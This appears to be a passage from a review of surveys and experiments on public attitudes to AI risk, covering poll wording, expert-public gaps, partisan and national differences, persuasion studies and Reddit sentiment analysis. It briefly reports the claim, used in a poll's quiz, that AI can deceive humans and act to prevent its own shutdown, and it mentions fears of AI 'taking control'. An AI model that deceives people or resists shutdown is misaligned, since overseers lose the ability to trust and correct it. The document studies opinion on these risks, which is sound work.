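On AI, the opt-in results look broadly sound. CBS found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it, as Quinnipiac did a week later with a probability sample. Blue Rose used web panels in March and found 57% saying "too fast", 26% "the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Pew's February survey found 63%, 19% and 2%, respectively. Differences of six or seven points matter, but they are small compared with the gap on the Holocaust question.

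Some pollsters test whether people are paying attention, for instance by telling them to choose a particular answer. *AI Toplines* (2026), from AIPI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) both weighted likely voters partly by whether they passed such checks. Weighting makes the results less precise. The institute's poll of 1,004 people has a margin of error of 4.7 points, about what a simple random sample of 435 would give. The AIPI poll of 1,007 has a margin of 4.2 points, equivalent to about 545. The Politico poll's reported margin of 2.2 points is that of a simple random sample of 2,064, with nothing added for weighting. A smaller stated margin therefore doesn't mean a poll is better. For polls of volunteers, the margin of error is also only a rough guide, because each person's chance of being selected is unknown.

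### Polls from advocacy groups

A group that campaigns on AI can choose which questions to ask, how to describe the technology and whether to publish the answers. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll is a good test case because it covered superintelligence at length and the descriptions respondents read are public. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults for the institute from 29 September to 5 October.

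In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. Examples included scientific discoveries beyond the reach of human researchers and planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations". The text then said that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents rated six benefits and six risks, and 67% accepted solving major scientific challenges as a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

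Most of that is balanced, but one sentence leans towards alarm. It says many researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and it leaves out researchers who expect a slower transition. The lists of risks, which included human extinction, may also have influenced later answers if the questions were asked in the order the report lists them.

After all this, 64% of respondents said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it is proven safe and controllable. That includes the 30% of respondents who said "never". The rest of the 64% accepted a condition that is hard to reject, since few people would want a superintelligence that nobody can control.

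The institute's summary is more slanted than the questionnaire. It reports only 5% support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but those respondents chose development "as quickly as possible". Another option, development through normal business processes, is arguably closer to the status quo. For superhuman AI, the two options together got 16%.

Another finding is partly circular. Among people who scored high on a quiz about current AI, 71% wanted expert-level AI stopped or delayed, compared with 45% of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe those things have a reason to want more caution, whether or not they know much else about AI.

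Some respondents also seem to have misread the questions. When asked how good a reason humanity's potential extinction was for not developing superhuman AI, 66% called it a good reason and 23% a bad one. Some of the 23% may have meant that extinction is unlikely, while others were probably confused by the word "not" or meant that extinction would be bad. The report describes all respondents as "randomly selected", but the pollsters recruited them by text message and from a panel of volunteers, and selecting randomly from such a panel doesn't produce a random sample of the public.

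Bryson Gillette published another survey in October 2026, this time of 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI that outdoes people at almost any task, with science, strategy and persuasion as examples. This is close to the usual definition, though "persuasion" may make people think of manipulation. Question order could matter more, since people who have just considered losing control of a machine are more likely to oppose building it.

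Support for an AI pause varies with the alternatives presented in the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose causes include AI risk, asked a more neutral question in 2023 and found 51% in favour and 25% against, compared with 58–61% in favour in YouGov's polls.

| Poll | Choice | For a pause or stop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30 |
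| Politico, 2026, in The Express Tribune | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Support, oppose or stay neutral | 51 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven, rated separately from other policies | 64 |

The samples and dates differ, but the order of the results makes sense. Many people who want slower development will choose a pause if the only alternative is to carry on, but will choose "slow down" if it is offered. The institute's respondents could support a pause along with other policies. Among those who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least some supported both. The 64% may show how many people find a pause acceptable, but it doesn't show how many prefer it to slower,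 regulated development.

### Concern without a prompt

Few people who expect AI to cause human extinction treat AI as a leading political issue. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the poll, 27% said humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, about 2% expected extinction and included AI, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely.

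Respondents could name only two issues, so those who left out AI may still care about it. Someone may put the cost of living first because the rent is due this month. They may also think extinction is decades away or that no politician can prevent it. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. The interviews took place before the hack of Hugging Face in July and the warnings from AI companies in September, so AI may since have become a higher priority.

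Many people may also have barely considered extinction until a pollster brought it up. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, people with low quiz scores were less likely than others to have thought about AI's long-term impacts, but 70% of them still said they were concerned. A concern that someone forms while answering can be sincere, but it is unlikely to affect how they vote.

AI also looks less prominent when people compare it with other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to select up to three likely causes of human extinction. The most common choices were nuclear war at 55%, climate change at 34% and a pandemic at 26%. People still chose from a list, so the poll doesn't measure how many would have thought of AI by themselves.

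For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open questions in March and April, instead of giving them a list of answers, and recorded their spoken replies. Concern was still widespread, although people also saw AI's potential. But the questions mentioned AI, so the replies show how people talk about it once someone else has raised the subject.

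## How views differ between experts and the public, between parties and between countries

AI experts expect more good from AI than the public does and see less risk in it. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate the same 71 statements about AI in ten years' time. The two groups ranked the developments similarly by likelihood and value (their average scores correlated at 0.73 and 0.86, respectively), but they differed in how high they scored them.

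### What experts and the public disagree about

Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales:

- Likelihood ran from "will not happen" to "will happen".
- Risk ran from low to high, for the respondent personally. (The researchers also asked about risk to society, but dropped it because the answers were so similar.)
- Benefit ran from useless to useful.
- Value ran from negative to positive, assuming the development came true.

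The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as the midpoint. A likelihood score of 18 therefore means that people leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that they saw an 18% chance. The table gives the experts' average first and the public's second.

| In 10 years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can optimise itself | 58 / 45 | 30 / 43 | 58 / 12 | 29 / −10 |
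| is more intelligent than humans | −6 / 18 | 16 / 49 | 12 / 5 | −4 / −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 | −51 / −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 | 3 / −34 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | 15 / −5 | −4 / −20 |

Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so a gap of less than 25 to 28 points on a single statement could be due to chance. By that standard, experts and the public don't clearly disagree about whether AI will be able to optimise itself, the starting point of an intelligence explosion, but they do disagree about whether self-optimisation would be useful.

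The public and the experts would dislike loss of control about equally, but the public leaned towards thinking it will happen and the experts leaned against. A campaigner who wants to bring the two groups together would need to argue about likelihood on this topic and about consequences on the previous one.

Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, but their own figures show the reverse, with the public at −43 and the experts at −81. The public even rated extinction slightly better than AI supervising people's private lives (−51). Careless answers may partly explain the public's milder score. The median member of the public finished in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of 75 ratings, although the researchers had already removed the fastest respondents and those who failed an attention check. Random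 clicking pulls an average towards zero, so it could also make the public look less sure that extinction won't happen. But it can't push an average past zero, so it doesn't explain why the public's and experts' averages for loss of control were on opposite sides of zero.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how people weigh risk against benefit when they judge AI as a whole. The formulas that best fit the answers were:

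- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The experts are more positive about AI because they see less risk and more benefit, not because they give risk less weight when judging AI's value. Benefit counts about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. But with the public's average ratings for risk (35) and benefit (−5), the experts' formula gives a value of −20, the same as the public's own score. When the researchers compared statements instead of people, the weights on risk were also nearly the same, at 0.48 for the experts and 0.50 for the public.

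Expertise may not fully explain the gap between expert and public views. The experts had a median age of 36.5 and 78% were men, while the public sample had a median age of 51 and was about half women. The comparison of averages doesn't adjust for these differences. The researchers found the experts through their own networks, conference lists and referrals. People who are enthusiastic about AI are also more likely to make a career of it.

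A similar gap exists in the United States. *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds* reports that 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. Both groups worried about false information, impersonation and misuse of personal data, but the public worried far more about jobs. In the German study, experts were at least as convinced as the public that AI will destroy many jobs, but they also leaned towards thinking it will create many (16, against −31 for the public), which may be why the prospect of job losses bothered them less.

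The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reports that experts expect 30% of US adults to use an AI companion daily by 2040, while the public expects 20%. The German public also expected less than experts from ordinary uses of AI, such as improving health (20 against 69) or helping with tasks (39 against 87). So the public's greater fear of losing control doesn't come from a general belief that AI will deliver what its makers promise.

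### When the public expects AGI

Pollsters seldom ask the public when they expect AGI. The closest item in the German study is the statement that AI will be more intelligent than humans in ten years. The public leaned towards agreeing (18) and the experts averaged near the midpoint (−6), but the gap was slightly too small to rule out chance. An average near the midpoint could mean that most people are unsure, or that half are confident it will happen and half that it won't.

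The wording also affected the scores. When the statement was that AI "is ahead of humans in its abilities", the experts' score rose to 25 and the public's to 30. Presumably some experts think a machine can outperform people without being more intelligent, a distinction that also makes AGI hard to define. Brauner and colleagues published these results in August 2025, so the answers don't reflect AI developments since then.

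### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Roser notes that only around one in ten in either party were more excited than concerned. Each party makes up roughly half of the sample, so the margin of error for the seven-point gap is about four points, and the difference is probably real.

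In both 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI (Tech Brew, *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, 2025). By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). The Republican figure had fallen nine points from 59% in 2023, when the 15-point gap would put Democrats at about 44%. From 2023 to 2026, Democrats' concern rose by about 12 points and Republicans' fell by 10. The national figure stayed at 52% because the two changes cancelled out.

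The gap was much wider in the September Economist/YouGov poll, where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Some of the difference arises because Pew Research Center counts independents who lean towards a party among its supporters, while YouGov reports independents separately, so the partisans in its groups are more committed. The questions also differ, and many Republicans may be uneasy about AI without calling its risks very serious. The hack of Hugging Face and the warnings from AI companies also came between the two polls and may have affected Democrats more.

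The most obvious explanation for the reversal is the change of president, which The Washington Times (2026) links to the parties' views. President Trump's administration has promoted AI and loosened federal oversight of it. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, the parties saw AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI in 2025, by 54% to 36%, according to the South African news site IT-Online.

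Age could also explain some of the reversal, since adults under 30, whose concern has risen, lean Democratic. Separating the effects of age and party would require a breakdown by age within each party. Democrats are not uniformly hostile to AI either. In the same Axios Harris poll, 35% of them said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

### Where concern is high and where optimism prevails

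Pew and Gallup each published survey results from 37 countries in September 2026, and their findings seem to conflict. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June. In the median country, 37% were more worried than excited about AI and 41% felt both equally, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). But Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of its 37 countries, according to Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026). In 25 of them, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

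Both results can be right. The lists of countries may differ, and Gallup's question about daily life left out people who had never heard of AI. More importantly, people can like AI and worry about it at the same time. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 59% of respondents worldwide said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said that the products make them nervous, so at least 11% said both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) again found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness, often in the same people.

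In Pew's survey, the share of people mainly concerned about AI is highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%), according to a 2026 article by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ*. More people are mainly excited than mainly concerned in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh, though the excited are a minority even there.

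How much harm people expect from AI is a poor guide to how worried they are about it. In 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Yet in 2026, 76% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share anywhere, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor. Australians make nearly the same predictions about the economy as South Koreans but feel quite differently about AI.

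Few international surveys cover loss of control, but a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries did. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, slightly more than one in three people included the development of AI in their main worries about the coming five years, which put it ahead of immigration. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

### Why countries differ

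Income is the usual explanation for differences between countries. Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concerns are especially widespread in high-income countries. People in poorer countries may hope that AI will bring growth, while office workers in rich countries have good jobs to lose. Ipsos suggests that attitudes to the status quo also matter. People in Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and Colombia are among the most worried about environmental collapse, and are even more likely than others to think that AI's progress outweighs its harms. People who expect the present course to end in disaster may think a disruptive technology is worth the risk.

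But South Korea and Israel are rich and relatively unworried, and Brazil, a middle-income country, is as concerned as the United States. Yet Brazil was among the most positive countries in the Public First poll, along with Nigeria, Vietnam and India. Perhaps Brazilians expect AI to help the economy but still don't want it in their daily lives, or perhaps the two polls reached different kinds of Brazilians.

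Exposure to AI is a weaker explanation. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, told Euronews Next that people in wealthier countries have heard more about AI, and that awareness goes with a stronger belief that it will eliminate jobs. That may be true of jobs, but exposure doesn't explain concern about AI in general. In many countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than their compatriots to be mainly excited about it. In Greece, 52% of those who went online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those who were online almost constantly. Americans are also less likely than Germans or Japanese to have heard a lot about AI, yet more of them are worried.

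How much a country uses AI doesn't seem to determine how its people feel about it. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". But a survey for Google, which sells AI, found that chatbot use rose by 14 percentage points in India and 23 in Mexico within a year, and that 69% of respondents in each country were still more excited than concerned.

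Trust in government fits the differences between countries better. Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's comparison, where the average is 54%. Trust is highest in Southeast Asia, at 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, and Stanford HAI lists Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI. The causation could run the other way, because people who like AI have less reason to doubt the officials who oversee it. The reversal between American parties is better evidence that trust matters, because control of the government changed while the parties' relative wealth and familiarity with AI did not change much.

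## Experiments on whether arguments about AI risk change minds

In randomised experiments, arguments about AI risk usually shift people's answers to survey questions by only a few percentage points, or a fraction of a point on a rating scale. Researchers rarely check whether the shift lasts.

The simplest way to test an argument is to ask people the same question before and after they hear it. This shows how each person's answer changed, but not why. People may answer differently because they guess what the organiser wants, have had longer to think, or can't remember their first answer. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive different messages or, in a control group, no message. If the sample is large, the groups start out nearly alike, so the messages probably caused any later difference that is too big to be luck.

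A small AI Impacts poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, illustrates the problem with before-and-after answers. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. Ten arguments were serious, and the other was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Two of the serious arguments raised estimates less than the dummy did, and readers found most of the serious ones less compelling than the dummy. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, so much of the movement was probably noise.

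### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and Soares took audience questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

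About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. About half of the 89 worked outside academia, split almost evenly between scientific and other fields. Thirteen were retired, and only four were undergraduates.

For the main question, people estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their confidence in their estimate from 1 to 5, and said whether they agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

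The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because a median of banded answers can only move by whole bands. With each band counted at its midpoint, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02. Agreement that AI should be a global priority was already at 93% and rose to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

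Chance is a poor explanation for 29 people moving up and 6 moving down. That split is about 3,700 times more likely if each person who moved had a 29-in-35 chance of moving up than if both directions were equally likely ((29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / 0.5³⁵). But this calculation only addresses chance, and the result would be the same if the audience had moved out of politeness to the speaker.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

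| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before, and also moved up. It makes sense that newcomers would move most, since people who have heard the arguments many times have already taken them into account. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would create part of the pattern. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two of the experts moved.

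The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Even before the talk, 93% agreed with the global-priority statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Their responses can't show how the talk would affect people who would never have come. Some of those people might be easier to persuade because they have thought less about AI, while others might reject the whole idea.

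Without a control group, the effect of the arguments also can't be separated from the effect of the rest of the evening. If more people had wanted seats than the room could hold, the organisers could have assigned seats by lottery and also surveyed the people who missed out. Attendees heard a confident speaker, sat among others who mostly agreed with him, and then answered the same questions again. The anonymous poll probably reduced the social pressure but didn't remove it. The rise in confidence doesn't prove that people had considered their beliefs carefully, since pressure from a confident speaker could also raise confidence. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unpersuaded listeners were more likely to leave early, the matched results overstate the shift. The two researchers were also the speaker and the moderator. They did no later survey, so it is unknown how long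 the change lasted.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object to talk of extinction because it might distract from present risks such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. In 2023, for example, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than the products they already sell.

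Others deny that the two kinds of worry compete. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people who become concerned about one danger from AI generally become more open to worrying about others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in the critics' argument, such as the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. According to the paper, technology executives who push for self-regulation could distract from those harms, but it is doubtful that talk of extinction made them prominent.

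Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 American and British volunteers from Prolific, an online panel. Each person in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one topic: existential risk, immediate risks or benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

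People then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much higher or lower the readers of existential-risk headlines scored than the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck alone.

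| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
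| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive. They would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

The negative estimate, from Study 2, is the best evidence for the critics. It narrowly misses the 0.05 significance threshold after adjustment, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The unweighted average of the two impact estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small distraction effect even if it were real. People who have just read about extinction may also rate the impact of job losses lower by comparison, without caring any less about them.

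The null result in Study 3 makes a large distraction effect from these headlines unlikely, because the unadjusted p-values imply 95% confidence intervals that reach no lower than about −0.2 on the ten-point scales.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis with separate ratings, though, so participants could raise one without lowering another. Attention, newspaper space and research money are more limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Critics often mean this second kind of distraction. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), for example, argues that narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do, which researchers can't test by showing headlines to volunteers.

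### Which arguments and messengers persuade

Campaigners who want action on AI may do better to talk about jobs and children than about extinction. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

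This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether any message changes their minds. A message could lose most of its comparisons and still persuade the people who read it. Only three messages represented each theme, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. Three of the four researchers, including Trippenbach, work for organisations with an interest in AI policy. They attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, which the test did not examine.

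In the AI Impacts poll, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or change that comes too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a hostile agent did less well. This fits the polls in which more people worry about misuse than about autonomous AI. The ranking is imprecise, though, because there were only about 45 people per argument.

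Counterarguments mattered more. In an early round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Kestin also raised objections at Harvard, but most people who changed their estimates there increased them. One difference is that Soares was there to answer the objections.

Appeals to expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll. One reader suggested in a comment that the argument's use of 5% as an example of the risk experts see may have led people who had started with a higher figure to lower theirs. Expert authority can also increase support for AI, as messages about scientific consensus did in two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026).

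Warnings from the heads of AI companies seem to persuade only some people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to scripts about AI risk in July and August. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The August script replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack, and both groups found catastrophic risks more plausible. Most participants hadn't heard of the hack, and many were horrified. A real incident may well persuade people better than a warning from someone famous, but this comparison can't prove it, because Engagious did not assign the scripts at random and also made other changes to them, including adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction.

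The news outlet may matter as well. In *AI x risk in the news*, average concern rose by 1.5 points on a 0–10 scale after items from The Economist and CNN, and by 0.7 to 0.9 after items from Fox News. But the items differed between outlets, so their content could explain the difference as easily as trust in the source.

Telling people that the danger is close does little to change their views. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and gave some of them a forecast that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), each of these forecasts raised concern about unemployment, but the earlier dates generally raised it no more than the later ones. None of the forecasts changed support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

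### Action and lasting effects

A larger experiment did change views on policy. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictional politician, and the control group read none. The statements were about jobs and the economy, not extinction.

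In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People whose earlier views conflicted with a statement tended to shift the most.

The pessimistic statement did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and the other two statements made them about three points less willing. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did.

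These effects may be larger than the same words would have in ordinary life. Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and few people read the news that carefully. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, similarly argues that survey experiments probably overstate chatbots' power to persuade, because people can avoid the conversation outside a survey.

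About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining differences between the groups in the policies they wanted. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in the meantime, and may have weakened the effect of a statement that people had read once. The follow-up was also less sensitive than the original. With around 750 people in each group, a difference between two groups would need to be about five points to be distinguishable from chance. The follow-up would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but could have missed one half that size.

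## What text analysis of Reddit and other platforms shows, and whose views it captures

In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Reddit comments about AI were more negative than the sample average on r/Futurology and more positive on r/singularity. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) sorted 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits for this analysis, published as *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*. The comments are more than three years old, so they show how people reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4 rather than what they think today.

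### How the Rochester study sorted comments

The researchers, from the University of Rochester, searched Reddit for 14 terms, including "AI", "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "Midjourney". They kept comments from 30 November 2022 to 8 June 2023 and removed duplicates and bot-generated text.

The researchers used a topic model called BERTopic to find out what the comments were about. It converts each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the similar ones. It also lists the words that are unusually common in each group, which the researchers use to name it. A group with the words "job", "replace", "worker" and "automate", for example, became "AI and Job Automation".

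BERTopic found 232 topics, and the ten largest covered only 29% of the comments. The biggest, with 1,488 comments, was about whether AI is conscious or intelligent. "AGI and GPT Models" had 701 comments, about 2% of the total, and job automation had 581.

To measure attitudes, the team used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to label each comment positive, neutral or negative. They then calculated each forum's share of all the positive comments and its share of all the negative ones. In the table, a forum leans negative if its share of the negative comments is larger than its share of the positive ones.

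| Subreddit | Comments | Authors | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | 6,797 | 2,674 | Positive |
| r/technology | 2,440 | 1,864 | Negative |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 1,761 | 846 | Positive |
| r/Futurology | 1,498 | 1,020 | Negative |
| r/artificial | 1,259 | 727 | Negative |
| r/aiwars | 1,227 | 249 | Negative |
| r/OpenAI | 1,177 | 736 | Positive |
| r/wallstreetbets | 1,087 | 740 | Positive |
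| r/ChatGPT | 853 | 593 | Positive |
| r/slatestarcodex | 665 | 275 | Negative |

By the same measure, the AGI topic leaned positive, while job automation and AI consciousness leaned negative. Discussion on r/Futurology and r/wallstreetbets, a forum about risky stock trading, focused more on social effects such as lost jobs, while discussion on r/technology and r/ArtificialInteligence focused on technical progress.

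Qi and colleagues describe the AGI topic as having a higher percentage of positive than negative comments. This means the topic made up a larger share of the sample's positive comments than of its negative ones, which shows only that comments about AGI were more positive than the rest of the sample. For example, if the whole sample had 5,000 positive comments and 10,000 negative ones, and the AGI topic had 300 positive and 500 negative, the topic would make up 6% of the positive comments and 5% of the negative ones, even though more of its comments were negative than positive.

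It also doesn't show that the commenters welcomed AGI. The researchers' example for this topic is a comment asking whether GPT-5 would be a completely new system or an upgrade of the previous one. Someone can be curious about that without wanting AGI. People who were worried about AGI may have written about jobs or consciousness instead, and BERTopic probably then put their comments in one of the negative-leaning topics.

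A negative comment about AI may express disbelief rather than fear. One comment that the researchers chose as an example of mistrust argued that GPT-4 doesn't understand what it is doing and that AI is "just another marketing buzzword". The commenter seems to think AI is overrated, which is almost the opposite of fearing that it will take over. r/Futurology's negative lean could come from fear, disbelief or both.

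Some comments may not be about the kind of AI the researchers had in mind. The second-largest topic, with 1,424 comments, was "AI in Gaming and Strategy", and its most typical words included "game", "player" and "chess". Players have long called a game's computer opponent "the AI", so a keyword search would also find complaints about a badly programmed one.

### How reliable the labels are

Two researchers labelled 200 of the comments by hand, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.63, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the three labels were equally common, this would mean that the researchers disagreed on about one comment in four, which suggests that many comments have no obviously correct label.

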